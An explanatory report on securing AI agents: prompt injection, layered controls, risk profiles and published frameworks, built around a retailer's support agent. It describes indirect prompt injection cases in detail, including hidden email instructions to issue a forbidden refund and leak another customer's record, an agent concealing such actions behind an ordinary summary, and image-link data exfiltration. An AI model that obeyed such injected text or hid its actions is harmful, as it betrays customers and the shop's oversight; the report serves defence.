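# Choosing AI agent security controls by risk profile: what partial adoption protects and which controls depend on others

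## What an agent security stack contains

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that uses tools, data and memory and takes actions to carry out multi-step tasks. When it makes an error, it may therefore delete files, send messages or move money rather than just give a wrong answer. Organisations surround agents with controls, which are specific safeguards such as a credential that expires after a few minutes or a requirement that a person approve a payment. Controls that act at the same point form a layer, and all the layers around one agent form its stack. Most published advice recommends using several layers at once, which security engineers call defence in depth. Partial adoption means deploying some layers and leaving out others, whether deliberately or not.

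### From text to action

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and fills in the details, such as a refund of 80 pounds on order 5512. Ordinary software around the model reads the message, performs the operation and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next step. Many tools now connect to models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) describes MCP as an open standard, led by the AI company Anthropic, that gives models one common way to call tools and get data back.

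An AI support agent at an online retailer might read incoming email, look up customer accounts, issue refunds and write replies. Suppose a stranger sends it an email asking when a parcel will arrive. The email also contains instructions, in white text on a white background, to refund a gift-card order that the shop never refunds and to send another customer's account record to an outside address. If the agent follows them, the stranger has carried out an indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. The white text only hides the instructions from people. Microsoft (2025) notes in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* that a plain text file or the data a tool returns can also carry an injection.

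Prompt injection works because language models don't separate instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection completely because a database can keep commands and stored values apart. A language model receives everything as one run of text and predicts what comes next, whether the words came from the developer or from a stranger's email. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever remove the flaw entirely. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes the same flaw as an inversion of trust. An agent should rank the developer's instructions first,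 then the operator's, then the user's, with outside material last, yet most agents treat what their tools return as if it had authority.

Researchers have staged an attack similar to the refund example. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 received a harmless request to summarise a thread on a telecom forum. Attackers had poisoned the thread and tampered with a tool. The agent marked a non-refundable gift-card order as refunded, then returned an ordinary-looking summary. Outside the laboratory, the security vendor Barracuda has found phishing emails that target AI assistants as well as human readers, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*.

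The success rate of such attacks depends a good deal on the model. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To count as a success, an attack also had to leave no trace in the agent's final reply. Participants saw the conversation beforehand and knew which action to aim for, so the researchers treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Even a low success rate per attempt offers little protection to a shop with a public email address, since an attacker can email it repeatedly.

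### One email through the stack

An input filter checks the stranger's email first. A classifier (a smaller model trained to recognise attacks) scores the text, and the filter passes the email on, blocks it or flags it. Microsoft sells such a classifier, called Prompt Shields. A second filter may read the agent's reply and hold back details such as account numbers. Detectors are the easiest defence to adopt because they need no change to the agent or the model, according to *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026). The paper re-evaluated several detectors on the raw tool output that an agent reads. At their default settings, they caught many injections but also wrongly flagged a fifth of harmless outputs, which at a support desk would delay many honest customers. David C thinks filters that search for known phrases do worse, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

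An email that passes the filter reaches the model, where the defences are training and instructions. The model receives the developer's standing instructions, the email and any account data, and produces a reply or a tool call. Developers train models to disregard commands inside data, and the retailer can add its own warning and mark the untrusted text. With Microsoft's Spotlighting technique, the retailer puts random delimiters around the text, inserts a special character between all its words, or encodes all of it, and tells the model never to obey anything in the marked text.

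Training against prompt injection has improved. On a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic figures in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Attacks that arrive through outside content, which is almost all the support agent handles, remain harder to stop. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed into the chat but 3.77% of those that arrived through outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

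Suppose the email gets the model to write a tool call for the gift-card refund. The call goes to the action gate, which allows, blocks or escalates each proposed action before it runs. The retailer's gate might check whether the order belongs to the person who wrote in, whether the shop refunds that kind of item and whether the amount is under a limit. A gift card fails the second check, so the gate blocks the call however persuasive the email was.

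Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested such a gate on two small open models, each facing 156 attack episodes. The models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of episodes, while a gate that tied permissions to the user's task let through 1.3% and 7.7%. These were fixed attacks on weak models, so the figures are better evidence of the gap between proposed and completed actions than of the rates a current product would show. The researchers also found that better checking cannot prevent harm that the rules allow, such as a refund on an eligible order when the parcel did in fact arrive.

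For cases like that, the gate can escalate to a person, who approves or refuses the proposed refund. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* says that program code, rather than the model, must decide when to ask for approval, because an injected instruction could otherwise make the model skip the request. The reviewer also needs to see the order record itself, because an attacker may have shaped the agent's summary. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks had to produce an innocent-looking final reply.

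An approved call still needs a credential, the digital key that the refund or account system requires. The system checks what the key permits, then allows or rejects the operation. If the key for this email opens only the sender's account, the attempt to look up another customer's record fails at this check. The same Microsoft text recommends giving each agent its own identity, separate from any user's, so that an administrator can narrow or revoke its permissions and trace what it did. Keys should also expire quickly; a developer guide from Microsoft recommends granting privileges only when an agent needs them and removing them after each use.

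David C endorses a stricter rule that an agent processing a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger. Taken literally, this forbids the support agent, or at least its refund tool. A retailer that still wants automatic refunds accepts a known risk and has to contain it with other controls in the stack.

The sandbox restricts what the programs run by the agent can do. The operating system checks each command against the files and functions the sandbox allows, then either runs it or returns an error. Red Hat, a software company, describes several versions in *Every layer counts* (2026), including a small virtual machine around each agent and kernel rules that limit which folders a process may read. A sandbox adds little protection for a support agent that only calls three or four tools. It starts to matter once the agent opens attachments or runs scripts.

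Egress control limits the outside network addresses that the agent can contact by checking each connection request against a list of permitted destinations and blocking the rest. Red Hat recommends listing domain names instead of IP addresses, because the IP addresses behind online services change too often to maintain. Egress control would stop the agent from posting the account record to the attacker's server, but not from putting the record in an email reply, which leaves through a permitted channel. It also would not stop an attack that Microsoft has had to block in its own products, in which the model outputs a link to an image whose address contains the stolen data. The reader's browser requests the image, so the request does not pass through a control on the agent's network.

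Logging and monitoring run alongside all of this, turning copies of the inputs, outputs and tool calls into records and alerts. David C suggests watching failed tool calls in particular, since attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack. If the retailer logs the three refunds the gate blocked on Monday, someone may act before the fourth attempt on Tuesday.

### Fixed rules and model judgement

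Some of these controls rely on a model's judgement of the email, and others apply fixed rules to what the agent does. In its 2025 account, Microsoft calls the first kind probabilistic, because they lower the chance that an attack succeeds, and the second deterministic, because they can guarantee that a particular attack fails even when a language model is used elsewhere in the system. Training, instructions and classifiers are probabilistic, and so is an action gate that uses an LLM judge, a second language model that assesses whether each action looks safe. Credentials, sandboxes, egress lists and rule-based gates are deterministic.

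Human approval is harder to classify. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts it among the deterministic controls, but Aljumaily and colleagues do not. Each is partly right. A rule that sends every refund above 100 pounds to a person is deterministic, but the person's decision is not, and it can vary with how tired they are.

The survey recommends deterministic controls wherever someone can state the security requirement outside the model. This seems sound, but the guarantee covers only what the rule expresses. Aljumaily and colleagues took 33 attack variants that worked and counted how many each of four deterministic gates would admit. A simple list of permitted tools admitted 27, naive checks on the details of each call admitted 18, hardened checks admitted 6, and permissions bound to the task admitted one. Fixed rules can't settle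 some questions, such as whether the lamp really was broken, and those need either a model's judgement or a person's.

Controls also differ in when they help. Filters and training try to prevent an attack from fooling the model. The gate, credentials, sandbox and egress list prevent harm when the model has been fooled. Logs help staff detect an attack, often afterwards, but do not stop it by themselves. Recovery comes last, when staff reverse the refund, revoke the agent's key and tell the customer. How much recovery helps depends on the action, since the shop can often get a refund back but cannot make an account record private again once a stranger has read it.

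### How published stacks divide the layers

The division used above is one of many, including those from Red Hat and Microsoft. *Securing Agentic AI Systems* (Arora and Hastings, 2025) proposes a seven-layer framework called MAAIS, and Chu's survey sets out another, the Layered Attack Surface Model (LASM).

| Scheme | Layers | Where human approval of actions sits |
|---|---|---|
| Red Hat (6) | Hardened platform; isolated runtime; process sandbox; guardrails; red teaming; identity and observability | Not listed |
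| Microsoft (4) | Model; safety system; application; positioning | Application |
| MAAIS (7) | Infrastructure; data; model; agent execution and control; accountability and trustworthiness; user and access management; monitoring and audit | Accountability and trustworthiness |
| LASM (7) | Foundation; cognitive; memory; tool execution; multi-agent coordination; ecosystem; governance | Tool execution |

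The schemes count different kinds of things. Red Hat devotes three of its six layers to confining the agent's software, while Chu puts sandboxing, output filtering, least privilege and the confirmation of actions in a single layer, because LASM classifies the places an attacker can strike, not the defences. Red teaming, Red Hat's fifth layer, means attacking one's own system to find its faults. It may improve the other layers, but it doesn't process emails itself. Microsoft's positioning layer concerns what users learn about the system. If a company reports "four layers out of six", readers therefore still know almost nothing about whether the gift-card refund would go through.

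The presence of a layer also doesn't show how well it works. Anthropic tested its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, against an automated attacker. With Opus 4.5, the attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with an older set of safeguards and 1.4% with an improved set. A checklist that records only whether safeguards are present would not distinguish between the two sets. The frameworks offer little help in judging effectiveness. Arora and Hastings checked MAAIS by matching its layers to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and ran no attacks against it.

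### Why organisations deploy only part of a stack

Security layers cost money and can interfere with the agent's work. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, adding text marking and a detector to the strongest gate cut the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 98% to 93% and made no difference against a fully compromised model. Human approval also adds delay. The simulation's most protective setup sent a person more than one approval request for every two ordinary tasks, and a shop that reviews refunds at that rate may gain little from using an agent.

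Builders may also lack the access that some controls require. Microsoft describes the application layer, where builders set permissions and workflows, as the only one they fully control. A retailer that rents its model cannot retrain it and usually cannot run detectors that read the model's internal state, like those *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) proposes. A retailer that buys a finished support agent may not control the application layer either. Some controls are not ready. When Red Hat published its six layers in May 2026, the process sandbox was a planned addition to its product and the gateway for tool calls was a preview.

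Some teams leave out security controls because the stakes are too low to justify the effort. For example, a malicious email from a stranger could do little harm through an agent that drafts replies for staff to send and has no refund tool or account access. Other teams leave out controls without deciding to. Red Hat observes that many deployments skip basic hardening because the default settings work and no one questions them, and that the people who build agents are rarely the people who secure them.

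So the retailer will probably run its support agent with part of a stack, and it needs to know whether that part protects the shop or only appears to. It also needs to know which part suits this agent, given what the agent may do and how far it acts without a person's approval. Finally, it needs to know which controls protect the shop on their own and which do nothing until another is in place.

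## How the risk profile of an agent is drawn up

A risk profile describes what an agent can reach and do, who might attack it, and how bad and how reversible a failure would be. Each entry affects the likelihood of a failure, its severity, or both. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, groups the factors under those two headings. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that an organisation can have a risk factor and still deploy successfully.

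### The factors one by one

The sensitivity of the data an agent can read determines how bad a leak would be. An agent that sees only the retailer's published returns policy has nothing worth stealing, whereas the support agent can open names, addresses and order histories. IMDA adds that persistent memory raises the risk, because the agent can carry sensitive data from one session into the next. The profile should record everything the agent's credentials can open, including records it has been instructed not to open, because a user can talk the agent into showing them if an instruction is the only limit. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance on this point by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.

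Exposure to untrusted content raises likelihood because it gives an attacker a way to reach the agent. IMDA contrasts an agent that reads a knowledge base that a trusted internal team maintains with one that reads the open web. The support agent is close to the worst case, since anyone with an email account can write to it. This factor is easy to underrate for internal agents, because a company's document store often holds supplier invoices, job applications and forwarded emails, all written by outsiders.

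IMDA counts access to external systems twice, because content coming in makes an attack more likely and data going out makes a successful attack worse. Outgoing channels are easy to overlook. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", counts any tool that can make a web request, load an image or offer the user a link to click as one (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025).

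The assessor asks how much damage each of the agent's actions could do and whether anyone could undo that damage. An agent that can only read a database cannot corrupt it. Among agents that can make changes, IMDA contrasts one that schedules meetings, which are easy to move after a mistake, with one that emails people outside the company. An action that creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale, is also hard to reverse. Reversibility lowers severity only if someone notices the mistake in time. The retailer can cancel a wrong refund on Monday afternoon, but perhaps not after the customer has spent the gift card.

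Agency is what an agent is permitted to do, and autonomy is how far it decides and acts without a person approving each step. The two vary independently. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* also classifies agents by both. IMDA, which calls agency "action-space", illustrates the difference with two software engineering agents. One can search and read any file without asking but can't change anything, so it has little agency but much autonomy. The other can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step, so it has more agency and less autonomy.

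More agency mainly raises severity, because the agent can do more damage. An extreme case is an agent that operates a computer through its screen and browser, which can do almost anything a person could do at that computer. More autonomy mainly raises likelihood, because an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable than one that follows a written procedure, and fewer people have a chance to catch its mistakes. IMDA expects likelihood to rise for similar reasons when tasks are complex or several agents interact.

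The likely attackers depend on who can reach the agent and what they would gain. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, distinguishes five kinds: outsiders who use the agent like any other user, people who plant instructions in content it reads, suppliers of malicious components, insiders, and attackers who have taken over a service the agent relies on. The main threat to the support agent is fraudsters who write to it. For an agent that installs add-ons, malicious suppliers matter more. An early audit of the marketplace for OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, found that 341 of 2,857 add-ons were malicious, according to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a study that classifies agent platforms.

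Who hosts the agent also affects likelihood. IMDA is concerned that an organisation using an agent run by a supplier may have little control over it and little visibility into how it works. This lack of visibility also makes the profile less certain, because the assessor has to take the supplier's word for some entries. Some organisations may not realise they have an agent to profile. Reid and colleagues note that suppliers are building agents into everyday office software, where staff get them by default.

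### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Scoring the factors separately misses the risk they create together. If an agent reads untrusted content, can open private data and can send messages out, an attacker can plant an instruction in the content telling the agent to fetch the data and send it out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. It has led to data-theft exploits against many products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitLab's Duo chatbot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outgoing channel. A vendor can't do that for a customer who assembles an agent from several suppliers' tools, so Willison advises users to avoid the combination.

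Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties within a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three and cannot restart in a new session with an empty context, the agent should not run autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to check them.

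| | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Exposure to untrusted content | [A] Process untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | Access to private data | [B] Access to sensitive systems or private data |
| Effect | Communicate externally in a way that could steal data | [C] Change state or communicate externally |
| Harm covered | Data theft | The most severe results of prompt injection, including unwanted actions |
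| What to do | Avoid the full combination | Allow two per session, or supervise all three |

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, a booking or an account balance. For the support agent, the trifecta covers the theft of another customer's record but not the gift-card refund, which steals no data. The Rule of Two covers both because it adds state changes.

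Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary email assistant that receives a spam message containing a malicious instruction. If the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders, it loses [A] and never sees the instruction. If it has no access to the real inbox, it loses [B] and has no private email to leak. The developer can also restrict [C] by letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft before it is sent. Each design stops the attack at a different point and has a different drawback for the user.

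The term "lethal trifecta" no longer has a single meaning. Rittenhouse and Johnson warn against the same three capabilities as Willison, but Li and colleagues widen the third to include acting on external services, which brings it close to Meta's [C]. Two assessors could therefore both report that an agent "lacks the trifecta" and mean different things, so it is safer to list the properties individually.

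### When two properties are enough

Suppose an agent reads public product reviews and edits the shop's product pages but cannot access customer data. An attacker could post a review that gets the agent to delete listings or insert a link to a scam. The agent seems to have [A] and [C] but not [B], a combination that Meta's original diagram labelled "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised the rule for covering changes of state but objected to this label. He argued that untrusted input and the ability to change state can do harm even without access to private data, and that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

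Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without [B] may write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to its user's security, such as those inside a tight sandbox. On this reading, the live product pages count as sensitive, so the agent has all three properties and the rule requires supervision. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

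The reply makes the rule consistent, but the assessor must now decide which systems matter before counting properties, which is much of the work of a risk assessment. The reply also leaves out harm to anyone other than the user. One of Meta's examples of an agent with [A] and [C] is a research assistant that fills in web forms and sends many requests to arbitrary addresses. An attacker who hijacked it could flood strangers' websites with spam without harming its user. Meta lists spam among the threats the rule does not address.

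The other pairs leave risks too. An agent with [B] and [C] can delete production data by mistake, even without an attacker, and Meta says the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. An agent with [A] and [B] can pass on false information that an attacker planted. The harm depends on what people do with the answer, although Meta classes misinformation as a lower-consequence outcome. If a forged invoice leads the agent to tell the accounts team that a supplier has changed its bank details, an employee may pay the attacker. The rule is a quick and useful test for one severe kind of attack, but an agent that passes it still needs the rest of its profile.

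### Actions, agents, workflows and organisations

A profile also depends on whether the assessor rates the whole agent or each kind of action it takes. Before letting an agent handle its internal IT requests, Dayos, a business software company described in IMDA's framework, scored each type of ticket on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handled password resets and similar requests, about 60% of tickets, without an engineer's review. For another 30%, such as corrections to the way two systems exchange data, the agent diagnosed the problem and an engineer approved the fix. The remaining 10% included production deployments. Rating the whole agent at once would have given password resets and production deployments the same score.

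Rating actions separately can miss an attack made up of several ordinary actions. The support agent routinely opens customer records and answers emails, and it could leak data by doing both for the wrong person. The combination rules therefore apply to everything an agent can do, taken together, and Meta's rule applies to everything it can do in one session. An agent may change its properties during the session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. Persistent memory weakens this protection, because an instruction saved in one session can return in a later one.

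Dividing the work among several agents can hide the combination of Meta's three properties. Suppose the retailer replaces its support agent with one agent that reads and summarises emails, another that looks up accounts and another that sends replies. Each has only one of the properties. But if the stranger's instruction survives in the summary, the three agents together can still send out another customer's record. Help Net Security reports that most of the risk is removed if no single component has all three capabilities, but this holds only if the untrusted text stays in the component that received it. Reid and colleagues argue that such failures can't be broken down agent by agent, so an organisation has to govern the system as a whole. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means mapping every route untrusted data can take through the system.

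The number of agents across an organisation also matters. Reid and colleagues warn that many copies of one agent share the same flaws and can all fail in the same way. Twenty departments might each rate the same document assistant as a moderate risk, although one fault would expose all twenty. Agents can also affect one another unintentionally. In the industry consultations for their report, Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely link agents on purpose, but that employees' separate agents may interact through shared documents, calendars or code.

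Adding a tool can change an agent's risk profile. If the retailer adds web search to an assistant that reads internal documents, the assistant gains both a source of untrusted content and, through its web requests, a way to send documents out. Willison describes a single tool that supplied all three properties. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues that anyone might have written, open private code repositories, and publish what it found in a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. A risk profile therefore describes a particular configuration of an agent. For platforms that people commonly set up in different ways, Li and colleagues record a range instead of a single value.

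### Three agents profiled

The table profiles three agents the retailer might run. The document assistant answers employees' questions from internal files, which it can't change. The support agent issues refunds and answers emails on its own. The coding agent writes software, installs public packages and deploys changes to the live shop.

| Factor | Document assistant | Support agent | Coding agent |
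|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data | Contracts, salaries, business plans | Customer accounts and orders | Source code, production settings, customer database |
| Untrusted content | Some, in invoices and job applications | Every incoming email | Public packages, documentation, bug reports |
| Channels out | None intended; links and images in answers may create one | Email replies | Web requests and deployed code |
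| Worst plausible failure | Reveals a confidential file or repeats a planted falsehood | Sends accounts to a stranger or pays many false refunds | Destroys live data or installs a back door |
| Reversibility | Poor for a leak | Fair for refunds, poor for leaks | Good for most code, poor for stolen data or data without a backup |
| Agency | Low | Medium | High |
| Autonomy | High | High | High |
| Likely attackers | Insiders; outsiders who send documents | Fraudsters | Malicious package suppliers; insiders |
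| Host | Office software supplier | Retailer, using a rented model | Retailer, using a supplier's agent |
| Meta's properties | [B], often with [A] | [A], [B] and [C] | [A], [B] and [C] |
| Likelihood of attack | Low to medium | High | Medium |
| Severity | Medium to high | Medium to high | Very high |

Read-only access limits what the document assistant can damage, but it doesn't make the salary file any less confidential. The assistant's autonomy is high because nobody approves its searches, but this matters less than it does for the coding agent because the assistant has so little agency.

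Meta's example of an internal coding agent has only [B] and [C], because the developer filters everything the agent reads by author. The retailer's agent also has [A], since it installs packages written by strangers. Its risk is lower in one respect, because software can check code automatically and so bring ordinary errors to light quickly, as Reid and colleagues observe. These checks would not quickly expose a back door written to pass the tests.

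The support agent is also unusual, but because it pays refunds on its own. Reid and colleagues found that organisations mostly give customer-facing agents narrow, low-agency work, such as answering questions from a handbook. The support agent faces more attacks than the coding agent, but most of the successful ones would do less damage. Which of the two is riskier depends on how many attacks arrive and how much damage each one does, and the table's verbal descriptions aren't precise enough to determine that.

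### How far to trust the ratings

Careful, knowledgeable assessors can disagree about the same agent. Willison and Ayzenberg interpreted [B] differently and so reached different answers about one pair of properties. This one case doesn't show how common such disagreements are, but it arose from an ambiguous category, and other schemes have ambiguous categories too. Dayos puts access requests in its lowest tier, as low in severity and fully reversible, and permission changes in its highest, yet granting an access request would seem to change someone's permissions. A wrongly granted password reset can also be reversed, but an intruder may read data before anyone notices, and that can't be undone. Dayos's reviewers check only a sample of these cases, every two weeks.

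Rittenhouse and Johnson would let low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high, so rating an action's impact too low would remove its human reviewer.

Coarse scales introduce errors even when every estimate is right. Many organisations put likelihood and severity on a grid with levels such as low, medium and high. Suppose a yearly probability below 10% counts as low and one from 10% to 50% as medium, while any loss between 1,000 and 100,000 pounds counts as medium. A 12% chance of losing 2,000 pounds to duplicate refunds then scores medium on both scales. A 9% chance of losing 90,000 pounds to a data leak scores low for likelihood and medium for severity, so the grid ranks it below the refunds. On average, the refunds would cost 240 pounds a year and the leak 8,100, about 34 times as much. A grid can reverse the order like this only when the likelier failure causes the smaller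 loss. Agents may well fit that pattern, with frequent small mistakes and occasional serious breaches.

The likelihood rating also depends on the period it covers. The 0.5% success rate that Dziemian and colleagues measured against the most resistant model looks low for one email. But if each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 200 emails would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Two assessors who agree on every fact could therefore choose opposite ratings if one is considering a single email and the other a month of emails.

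Explicit rules make it easier for two people to reach the same answer, though not necessarily the right one. Li and colleagues, for example, assign platforms to categories by observable properties, and each of the eight platforms they compared got a different profile. The most dependable entries in a profile are facts that someone can check, such as which records a credential opens or whether the agent can send email to any address. Estimates of likelihood are less dependable, and a range with a stated period, such as "one to ten successful attacks a year", shows the uncertainty more clearly than the word "medium".

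## How published frameworks assign controls to risk levels

A finished risk profile still leaves the retailer to decide which controls the support agent needs. Published frameworks handle that step differently. Some sort agents into tiers and list controls for each tier, while others adjust a standard list, limit what anyone should use an agent for, or offer a menu and leave the choice to the organisation. They give the support agent quite different answers, partly because they measure different parts of its profile.

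### Tiers: the AWS scoping matrix

AWS introduced its matrix in November 2025 in *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which sorts agents into four scopes and illustrates them with an assistant that arranges meetings. In Scope 1 (no agency), the assistant reads two people's calendars and suggests a time, and a person makes the booking. In Scope 2 (prescribed agency), it offers to send the invitation and waits for approval. In Scope 3 (supervised agency), a person asks for a meeting and the assistant books the best slot without asking for approval. In Scope 4 (full agency), the assistant books a meeting without being asked, after reading in an automatic summary of a call that six people agreed to meet on Friday.

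AWS lists controls for each scope under six headings, which it calls security dimensions. The table gives examples from each.

| Dimension | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Scope 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | User and service log-ins; read-only permissions | Checks on who is approving | An identity for the agent itself; delegated authority | Continuous checks; proof that the agent is genuine |
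| Data, memory and state | Permissions on files and local resources | Access by role; mostly read-only | Extra privileges only when needed | Access that changes with the agent's behaviour |
| Audit and logging | Activity and change logs | Records of recommendations and approvals | Every action, with the reasoning behind it | Continuous analysis of behaviour |
| Agent and model controls | Input and output checks; guardrails | An approval gateway | Sandboxed tool calls | Anomaly detection; automatic containment |
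| Agency perimeters | Hard-coded limits | Limits that change only with human approval | Limits evaluated while the agent runs | Limits that adjust themselves |
| Orchestration | A fixed sequence of steps | Tools that open only after approval | Tools the agent selects as it works | Several agents coordinating on their own |

Each step up the scale adds controls for a new kind of failure. In Scope 2, an attacker can try to forge or bypass the approval, so AWS recommends strong authentication for approvers, cryptographically signed decisions and approvals that expire. In Scope 3, nobody approves individual actions, so AWS recommends clear limits before the agent starts, a record of its normal behaviour to compare against, and an automatic kill switch. A Scope 4 agent also starts its own work, possibly when no one is watching, and AWS adds an override that the agent can't tamper with and a mechanism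 that halts the agent when confidence drops.

AWS's *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI* places an agent in Scope 3 or higher if it can change anything without a person approving that specific action. The retailer's support agent pays refunds on its own, so it is at least Scope 3. Whether it belongs in Scope 4 is less clear. In the framework, a person or a workflow that people manage starts a Scope 3 agent, whereas events in its environment can start a Scope 4 agent. An incoming email starts the support agent. Although a person wrote the email, that person is a stranger who may be attacking the shop. Scope 4 seems the safer reading, but it would require the retailer to run anomaly detection and automatic containment even though the agent mostly answers questions about parcels.

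The retailer could avoid this by having staff approve every refund and every reply, which would move the agent down to Scope 2. Approving refunds alone wouldn't be enough, since an injected instruction could still make the agent include another customer's account record in a reply.

The scopes also leave out much of the risk profile. Agency and autonomy can vary independently, but in the matrix they rise together, from none in Scope 1 to full in Scope 4. The retailer's document assistant, which can't change anything but chooses its own searches, has the permissions of Scope 1 without the fixed steps that AWS expects there. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) proposes a version with more dimensions. Data sensitivity doesn't affect the scope either, so an assistant that reads salaries and one that reads the returns policy can share a scope. AWS says on its reference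 page for the matrix that more sensitive data calls for stronger protection of an agent's memory, but it leaves that adjustment to the reader.

The table also gives Scope 1 agents hard-coded limits but gives the most powerful agents, in Scope 4, limits that adapt by themselves. Anyone who followed it literally might give the riskiest agent the least dependable boundary. AWS's later advice, in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, is firmer. The company recommends starting with fixed controls outside the model and expects some of them to stay in place for the foreseeable future, however well the agent performs.

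AWS's own lists also differ. The launch post puts input checks and guardrails, which are filters on what a model receives and produces, in Scope 1. AWS's *Why the location of your AI agent is a security decision* treats an organisation's existing computing, identity and network controls as sufficient for Scope 1 and first adds guardrails in Scope 3. The document assistant reads invoices and job applications from outsiders, which could contain injected instructions. Whether it has a filter for them would depend on which post the retailer followed.

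### Baselines, tailoring and overlays: NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) starts from a catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, which describes hundreds of security and privacy controls for all kinds of information systems, from account management to backups. US federal agencies have to use it, and many companies choose to.

A baseline is a ready-made selection from that catalogue. To choose one, an organisation rates how much harm would follow if the system's information leaked, became corrupted or became unavailable. Each rating is low, moderate or high, and the highest determines which of three baselines applies. The organisation then tailors the baseline by removing controls that don't apply, replacing impractical ones with equivalents, filling in details such as how long to keep logs, and adding controls for threats the baseline doesn't cover. An overlay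 is tailoring that someone has already done for a whole class of systems, such as cloud services or industrial equipment, so that organisations don't each have to repeat it.

For the support agent, the retailer might rate false refunds and a leak of customer accounts as moderate, and an outage as low because staff could answer the emails themselves for a day. The agent would get the moderate baseline. Unlike the low baseline, it includes least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access it needs, and a requirement to block network traffic unless someone has allowed it. If the retailer had been a little more optimistic and rated both leaks and false refunds as low, its starting list would have lacked these two controls, which are among the most useful for an agent, and someone would have had to notice and add them during tailoring.

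The rating depends only on harm, so it would be the same if the agent read only messages from staff or if a person approved every refund. The organisation accounts for autonomy and exposure to strangers when it tailors the baseline, and there it has to rely on its own knowledge of agents. A NIST baseline therefore reflects how sensitive an agent's data is but not what the agent does without approval, while an AWS scope does nearly the reverse.

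An overlay for agents would supply some of the missing knowledge, but NIST hasn't published one. It released a concept paper in August 2025 and plans five overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. In January 2026, it released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which covers systems such as those that assess loan applications. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed no draft of either agent overlay in early December 2026. Its latest update, on 20 October, renamed the project from "Securing AI Systems" to "Super Intelligence Systems" after an executive order required federal agencies to adopt the new term.

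The retailer would therefore have to write its own overlay for now, and may still have work to do after NIST finishes its overlays. DHInsights reports that these will assume an organisation already has baseline controls, and gives company copilots and coding assistants as examples of single agents. An agent that takes emails from the public faces different attackers from those two.

### A ceiling on use: the Five Eyes guidance

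In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance lists many controls, along with prerequisites that should be in place before any agent runs. Even with these controls, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also ask organisations to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may carry less risk.

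Within that limit, the agencies recommend deployment in phases. An organisation starts with a clearly defined task and narrow access, evaluates the agent continuously, and then widens its access and autonomy or takes them back after failures. The agent must not be able to move into riskier work on its own. A person should approve any high-impact or hard-to-reverse action, and the system's designers or operators should decide which actions those are.

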